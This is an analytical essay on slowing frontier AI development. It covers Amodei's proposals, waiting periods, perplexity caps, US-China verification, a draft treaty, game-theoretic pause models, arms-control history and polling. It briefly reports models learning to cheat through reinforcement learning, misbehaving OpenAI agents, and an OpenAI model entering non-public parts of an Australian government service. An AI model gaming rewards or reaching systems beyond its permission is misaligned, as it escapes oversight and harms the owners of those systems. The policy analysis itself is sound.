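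The limit also conflicts with what Amodei hopes to gain. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a nine-month lead can't provide even one year by itself. In mid-2026, the more careful measurements of the American lead ranged from four to eight months. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead, a rival that slows because it has less to copy, or an agreement with China.

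Using up the whole lead may not be worthwhile. Suppose the actor in the earlier expected-value model slows until its rivals catch up, which leaves it with a 50% chance of leading. With the base-case numbers, slowing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.6375, which is less than the 0.7575 for racing. But if haste carries a 50% risk of misaligned AI and care lowers it to 20%, slowing is worth 0.5875 and racing only 0.4875. So a leader should use up its whole lead only if the danger is high and the extra time removes much of it.

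### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay appeared on November 30, after Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In it, he proposes legislation based on five principles, most of which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
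2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. Governments pace the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

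Only the last two would directly slow anyone down. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei chose this form because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, so a law against any use of AI in AI research would forbid much harmless work.

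Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, estimated how much delay these measures would cause. The first milestone in the table is an AI that can do research as well as the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
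|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. They also assume companies apply the wait to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the estimate assumes it stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic also delayed a large training run by six weeks while its other research continued. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

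A 60–90 day waiting period would therefore fit within Amodei's limit, because two months is less than a quarter of a nine-month lead, about the proportion he proposed to ChinaTalk. But by the time AI could do most office work, the wait might have used up five months, more than the whole lead in cybersecurity.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks safety will require many years of slowdown, not one or two. No lead over China is close to that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, which is as much slowing as Amodei supports. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would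 stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a limit and raise it in steps. The companies would need safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

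A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)]

where p_1 is the probability the model gave to the first word before seeing it, and so on. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing blindly among eight words each time. Better models have lower scores. One attraction of the measure is that an inspector could run every company's model on the same unpublished text and get a single number for each.

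Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because a company that had reached the limit could still use rewards to make its model better at long tasks without improving its text prediction. That would be a bad direction, since models have learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

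Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the objection is sound regardless. It counts against using perplexity alone. A set of private tests that included long tasks would be harder to get around. Someone would still have to decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough for the next step. Amodei's fifth principle has the same difficulty. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgments, and would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

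An inspector could check compliance with such a cap by counting chips. The cap would have to cover all research, not only the final training of a model. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, because better algorithms have produced most of the recent gains. But to find those algorithms, companies need computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

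### The White House Accord

The American government has accepted a small part of Amodei's plan. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported the resulting deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

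None of these measures limits how fast companies develop AI. An auditor can report that a company has ignored its own controls, but a company that follows them may go as fast as it likes. The standards could slow companies indirectly if they required lengthy tests before each new model, though companies could respond by testing faster. Amodei compares the accord to his first step, on embedded evaluators, but it has no equivalent of his second, in which companies would agree on a speed. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company can abandon them if it thinks they are making it lose the lead.

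### Would a leader ever spend its lead?

The strategy requires a leader both to get ahead and to slow down, and the first is much more popular. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, quotes Trump's answer to Amodei, in which he said that the United States is ahead of China in AI and "frankly I want to keep it that way". A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had warned that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. If a one-month delay is too long, no realistic lead is large enough to let a leader slow down.

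Uncertainty makes this worse, because a leader will see its rival's models catch up within months if it slows too much, but may see nothing wrong until there is a disaster if it slows too little. A cautious official could therefore always find a reason to wait for a slightly larger lead before slowing down.

Amodei's change of mind suggests that fear may matter more than the size of the lead. He thought a slowdown was impossible in January and necessary in September, although the United States had not pulled far ahead in the meantime. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about governments. It takes a fairly pessimistic view of regulation at present, but argues that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

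Companies have already paused work when something alarmed them. According to Axios, Altman told an interviewer that the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI later paused again and cancelled the release of a model. These cases show that a leading company can give up weeks or months of progress. But each pause came after something had gone wrong, and the strategy needs leaders to slow down before the first irreversible mistake. An automatic waiting period would help because it would apply to every major new model, without anyone having to decide when to slow down.

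Commercial pressure is a separate problem. American companies as a group lead China, but any one company's lead over the others is much smaller, if it exists. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, China might still be behind the United States, but Anthropic would probably be behind OpenAI and Google. One company can wait 14 days on its own, but a delay of several months requires a rule that applies to all of them.

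Anthropic is also going public, and it filed for the share sale six weeks after the first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to postpone the sale. According to Fortune's October report on the filing, public shareholders would have almost no control, so they could not simply order the company to hurry. But Anthropic would still need enormous revenue to pay for chips, and it earns revenue by selling capable models.

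Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection to the race to the top is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which pushes other companies to do both. This is worthwhile only if the benefit of the safety practices that spread outweighs the time lost to racing, and Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. Anthropic could also slow down somewhat and keep much of the benefit, since Amodei admits that a company doesn't have to be first to influence the others.

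Embedded evaluators are a recent test of whether good practices spread. Within days of Anthropic's commitment in September, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they would do the same. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. This is better evidence for a race to the top than stories about recruits, though the general alarm over Hugging Face also helped the practice spread. But the practice is a form of inspection, which slows a company only a little. A harder test will be whether any competitor copies Anthropic's 14-day wait.

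### Is pacing a gift to China?

Critics who see AI strategy as a competition think even a modest slowdown helps China. The Patriot Post argues that Amodei wants the United States to hold back before it knows whether China will, and that China can meanwhile go on smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and stealing models.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win in AI and thinks the plan threatens both. One is to reach superintelligence first. The other is to make the open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei's plan requires an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once other people have copied it.

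The fullest reply to the worry about superintelligence is Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. Parrack argues that America's roughly ninefold advantage over China in computing power matters more than its few months' lead in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to computing power, so Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

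Parrack also considers what happens if the two countries' models stay equally capable. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and China uses half of its unit for research. If one American programme matched this, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI systems, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American companies each matched China separately, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

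If Parrack is right, a rival drawing level in the worked example is less dangerous than it looks, because the United States could pull ahead again. It would then be reasonable to use up more of the lead. But the argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips, and an agent that finds a new kind of weapon first may not need many copies. Amodei has a similar answer, and asks Congress to pass three bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

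Others reply that a slower leader also slows its followers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin goes further and calls it "complete BS" that China would keep going and win if the United States slowed down. The evidence on Chinese companies supports the more modest claim that fast followers would lose some speed. If a third of their progress came from copying, a nine-month lead would allow 13.5 months of delay.

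Parrack adds that pacing may slow a company very little. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier company might avoid such setbacks. The time saved could make up for a short waiting period, but hardly for a delay of a year.

None of these replies deals with open-weight models. If other countries build their industries on Chinese models, more American chips won't necessarily win them back. But rules that covered only the most capable systems would still let American companies release weaker models openly, so how much harm the plan does here depends on where a law sets its thresholds.

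### Who should set the pace?

Other critics accept that AI should slow down but don't trust the companies to arrange it. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which would be asking the government to require practices it has already adopted. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the law requires bank supervision and enforces it with heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that legal backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

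Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators working alongside the company's staff earned a fifth as much for the same work, they would eventually apply to join the company, and if they earned the same, they would depend on people with an interest in the company's success.

Amodei concedes some of this. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A month after Karpf's article, Anthropic described an arrangement that is stronger in one respect than Karpf feared (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Six METR staff members have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their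 reports. However, Anthropic granted this access voluntarily and could withdraw it, and the evaluators can't stop a training run.

Coordination between companies also raises suspicion, because competitors who agree to release products more slowly may be running a cartel rather than protecting the public. American antitrust law restricts such agreements, and the companies have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call that request a ruse. If the government set the pace itself, companies would not need an exemption, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

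The second essay answers much of this criticism. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model's release and its use inside the company, with licensed testers and a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A firm that only wanted favorable rules would have little reason to ask for this. But it would still gain if its rivals had to bear costs it already pays, so lawmakers have good reason to take advice from outside the industry on where to set the thresholds and how long the waiting period should be.

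Democrats may soon have the chance to write the rules for AI, since they take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). A law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he has so far refused to slow down.

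## Can rival states slow down together?

If a leading state and its rival both slow down, the leader keeps its lead, which removes the main objection to caution in the competition frame. The delay can last as long as both states keep to it. But each state has to be able to check that the other has slowed down, and to act in time if it hasn't.

An agreement therefore needs a limit that both sides can measure, a way to detect cheating before it pays, and a response that takes away the cheater's gain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses the timing as a condition. A state can restart its own programme before a secret project overtakes it only if

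D + ℓ < T

where D is the number of months it takes to detect the project, ℓ is the number of months it takes to restart, and T is the number of months the project needs to draw level. Suppose T is eight. If detection takes five months and restarting takes two, the honest side has a month to spare. If detection takes seven, the honest side catches the cheater and still loses its lead.

### Ways to check a limit

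Most proposals limit computing power, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. In the pause that *AI 2040: Plan A* describes, each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters and would have to make their research transparent. The table compares the main methods.

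| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Feasible for new chips; no full register of old ones exists |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips on the site, and perhaps forbidden training | Secret sites and disguised training | Visits are feasible now; reliable checks on use need more research |
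| Monitoring power | Large sites, including undeclared ones | Small sites, and the purpose of the computing | Feasible now for large sites |
| Embedded inspectors | Unreleased models, new methods and broken rules | Work in other places, and records that staff withhold | Some companies admit them; rival states do not |

An inspectorate could register each new chip at the factory, but it would also have to find the chips already in use. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 16 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, so inspectors who started with an error that large could miss a very large project. China also makes some of its own chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to Nvidia's sales records.

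An inspector who knows where the chips are still can't tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Yonadav Shavit proposed one solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a compact fingerprint of the model weights it was handling, and the developer would keep full records of every training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, repeat part of the recorded training, and check whether the fingerprints matched.

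Rival states wouldn't have to check many of each other's chips. If one state used 1% of the chips in a data centre for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But rival states have never used a system of such checks, and each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the chips or the software. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several technical problems that researchers must solve before countries can prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties.

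Power use is easier to observe. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site like that has substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts, and a developer could hide that in an ordinary factory. The developer could also spread one training run over many small sites, though the run would be slower because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

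Embedded inspectors could see what the other methods miss, including a new algorithm that makes a small cluster far more capable. But both governments know that a rival state's inspectors, given the access METR's staff have at Anthropic, could pass the algorithm to their own government. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find undeclared sites.

### Why limits on computing power weaken

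A limit on the computing power used to train a model only indirectly limits what the model can do, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. At that rate, developers would need about two years and seven months to match, within the limit, a model that takes 10^26 operations today, which is more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed. If the agreement also slowed algorithmic progress so that the computing needed only halved each year, they would need more than six and a half years.

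Falling prices make this worse by increasing the number of groups that could cheat. Suppose the price of each operation also falls by a quarter every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $12.5 million next year and $200,000 in three years. Two governments that had agreed to slow down would by then have to stop thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups from training such a model.

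Governments could lower the limit every year to compensate for better algorithms, but it would eventually cover computers that people use for ordinary work. They could instead restrict the research that produces those algorithms. This would address the cause, but inspectors would find research much harder to detect than a data centre.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a complete draft agreement published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt progress towards superintelligence rather than slow it because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever built it. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce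 the halt, and people could keep using existing AI that is safe.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only at a registered, monitored site |
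| Research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect | Banned |

The rules on chips and training support each other. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s carry out about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, so a cluster small enough to escape registration couldn't reach it quickly. But it could complete a run of 10^22 operations in 18 days without declaring it. A hundred such clusters together could in principle reach 10^24 in the same time, which is one reason to ban research on training across scattered sites.

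Under the draft treaty, an international technical body would track chips and inspect their use. If a state broke the rules, the others could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage or force against its AI facilities. They could also act against a state that never joined. These measures are a stronger response to cheating than most proposals include, but a threat to attack a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe and dangerous to carry out. Each side would also need to be very sure of its evidence, because a mistaken attack could start the war that the treaty is meant to prevent.

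The ban on research would also be intrusive, because governments would have to decide which ideas are too dangerous to study. An authoritarian government could use that power against researchers it disliked. Critics have also asked how the halt would end. The treaty's governing body could relax the rules once alignment was better understood, but its members would have to agree that it was understood well enough.

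Scher and colleagues say many of their numbers are guesses that need further study. They thought the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that better AI or new training methods could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist. Their warning about training methods matters more a year later. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations now achieves what would have taken 6 × 10^24 when they wrote the draft.

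### How long a verified pause could last

In Gan's model, a pause can become harder to maintain even while both countries obey it. A follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. Both then stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

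Each country receives 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer from the other receives 3.2. Inspections discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught in time falls back to the 1 it would get from racing. Cheating stops being attractive when

m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)] = 0.383/w.

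The agreement gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race would, but monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of discoveries a month. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Monitoring can stay within that limit and still deter cheating only if a cheat needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

At the start it needs 12. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

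| Month of the pause | Months a cheat needs to draw level | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. A two-month delay in restarting shortens it to 10.9 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

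The payoffs are invented, so the dates only illustrate how the factors interact. The standard for deterrence is also low. At the minimum rate of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of success, and is deterred only because it would lose so much if it failed. A government that feared permanent defeat would want its rival's chance of success to be lower. Keeping that chance below 10% at the start of the pause would require 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

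In Gan's model, the time available shrinks because chips accumulate, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep it from shrinking. The five-year pause in *Plan A* would probably need a rule of that kind. Such a rule would be expensive, since the same chips serve customers, and it wouldn't prevent secret progress in algorithms.

Extreme danger can also undermine an agreement. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. The rest of Gan's model uses a scenario in which the chance is 80%, and a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible until six months of safety research have made racing less deadly.

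The benefit of a joint pause also depends on what happens after it. If the danger ends when the first country completes its transition to AI that surpasses human experts, a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the second country also has to complete it safely, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%. In that case, an agreement that didn't cover how both countries restart would lose most of its benefit.

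### What governments have done

Governments have not agreed on any limit. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit that week. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also planned a dialogue on AI for November and an agreement on crisis communications between their armed forces. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement".

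The two governments announced the channel on September 26. The same day, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal on October 2, after he had announced the voluntary accord with American companies.

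These positions conflict less than they seem to. A leader who wants to keep racing can still want to avoid an accidental war, and a warning system doesn't require slowing down. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but they value AI so much for competition that strong joint action is very difficult.

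Bessent described the next steps in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue would let the two countries share methods for testing AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi called for human control.

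Eleven days later, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China. A shared duty to disclose incidents could make later inspections easier to accept. But the proposal sets no limit on capability or computing power, and Trump had just rejected global rules. For now, the compact is more likely to produce common principles than a joint slowdown.

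### What an incident channel can achieve

The new channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there might suspect American spies. A prompt warning could give them another explanation and help them shut out the model.

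The government receiving the warning would still need a reason to believe it, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Evidence such as the model's activity records would help, but sharing it could reveal secrets. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither the U.S. nor China had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel, which incidents the two governments must report, or what should happen after an alert.

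Even with those details settled, such a channel would not sustain a slowdown. It sets no limits, relies on each side to report its own activity, and imposes no penalty for silence, so a government with a secret project would not disclose it.

Direct lines of contact can help rival states manage crises, but they don't necessarily slow an arms race. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline let leaders explain themselves in later crises, but the Soviet nuclear stockpile still grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 40,000 by 1986. Such lines also help only if both sides are willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

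### Lessons from arms control

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that enemies can limit a technology they both consider vital. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each could count the other's silos and submarines from satellites, so neither had to rely on trust. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added more. A limit on computing power has the same weakness, since better algorithms let developers do more with each permitted chip.

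The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 in total. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This shows that rivals can accept inspectors at their own sites, and that inspectors can sometimes check one fact without learning much else. Inspection would be harder with AI, because a stolen or secretly trained model can be sent out of a building over a network.

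That treaty also shows that detection alone is not enough. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it, but Russia denied this and kept the missile in question. The only response left was to withdraw, which the United States did in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports the sceptics. It banned a whole class of weapons but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, employing tens of thousands of people under cover of civilian research. The programme survived for almost two decades despite satellites and spies. It continued even after 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described the programme to the British.

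Large AI data centres resemble missile silos because they are expensive, fixed in place and visible from above. Research on algorithms is more like biological research, because small groups can do it in ordinary buildings and most of it has peaceful uses. A treaty to slow AI development is therefore easiest to check while the most capable AI still needs enormous data centres, and becomes harder to check as better algorithms reduce that need.

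Missing a violation could also be more dangerous than it was in earlier arms control. A few hidden missiles made little difference to countries that each had thousands, and the Soviet biological programme never cancelled out America's nuclear deterrent. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, one hidden project could be enough to gain it. People who believe most strongly in that advantage therefore have the most to gain from a treaty, but they need the strictest verification to trust one. Someone who thinks the first owner would get only a few months' head start could accept much looser checks.

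Negotiations can take a long time. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, followed nine years of intermittent talks. At that pace, talks starting now would finish in late 2035, the year *Plan A* would begin its pause. A crisis can speed up negotiations. After five years of failed talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They could not agree on how to inspect for underground tests, so they left those out of the treaty, and testing moved underground and continued for decades.

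## Does talk of a race distort judgment?

A government that considers slowing down must first judge its rival, and Karnofsky doubted that people would judge well. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he expected them to overrate the competition frame for reasons that have little to do with AI. He thought people get more excited about helping a good side beat a bad one than about sparing everyone a disaster caused by sloppy design, and that they are too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favoured country or company is also much more exciting and lucrative than restraint. Falling behind a frightening rival is easier to dread than misaligned AI, which is abstract and reminds people of *The Terminator*.

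Karnofsky offered these as impressions, without data. The evidence since 2021 supports some of them much better than others.

### Money, heroes and science fiction

The strongest evidence concerns the financial interests of those who promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three co-authors into who promotes the story of a race with China. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars from the government for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner started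 a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

People can profit from a true warning, and someone who really expected a race might well invest in it. A stronger sign of distortion is that companies use the same race to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with companies that would use those chips, says America wins by withholding them. They can't both be right, and each company's advice suits its own business.

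There is less evidence that people are too sure who the good side is. Some politicians do sound sure. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports warnings from Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks that cast the United States as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain". But people who spend hours thinking through a race may see it differently. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a strategy game called Intelligence Rising, whose players tend to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and AI companies as less responsible than either. These portrayals aren't evidence of how careful China is, but they suggest that people don't automatically favour their own side.

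*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump, however, has blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it. They see one benefit in this complacency, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't start a war to prevent it.

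### What the public prefers

If Karnofsky is right about enemies, we would expect people to care more about beating China than about keeping AI under control. Most Americans tell pollsters the opposite. About eight in ten want the government to prioritise human control (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Slightly fewer than half consider competing with China highly important (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

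People can rate both goals highly when they don't have to choose, as many did in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Questions that name a downside of caution are more informative. Gallup asked about slower development, and the survey Swartz describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* mentioned losing the lead to China.

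| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| RAND, 2,000 adults | How important is it, out of 10, that the United States leads the world in AI? | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
| Gallup | Keep safety and security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed, 11% unsure |
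| Change Research (Swartz), 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Regulate AI more strictly, even if the United States might lose its lead to China? | A majority for stricter regulation |
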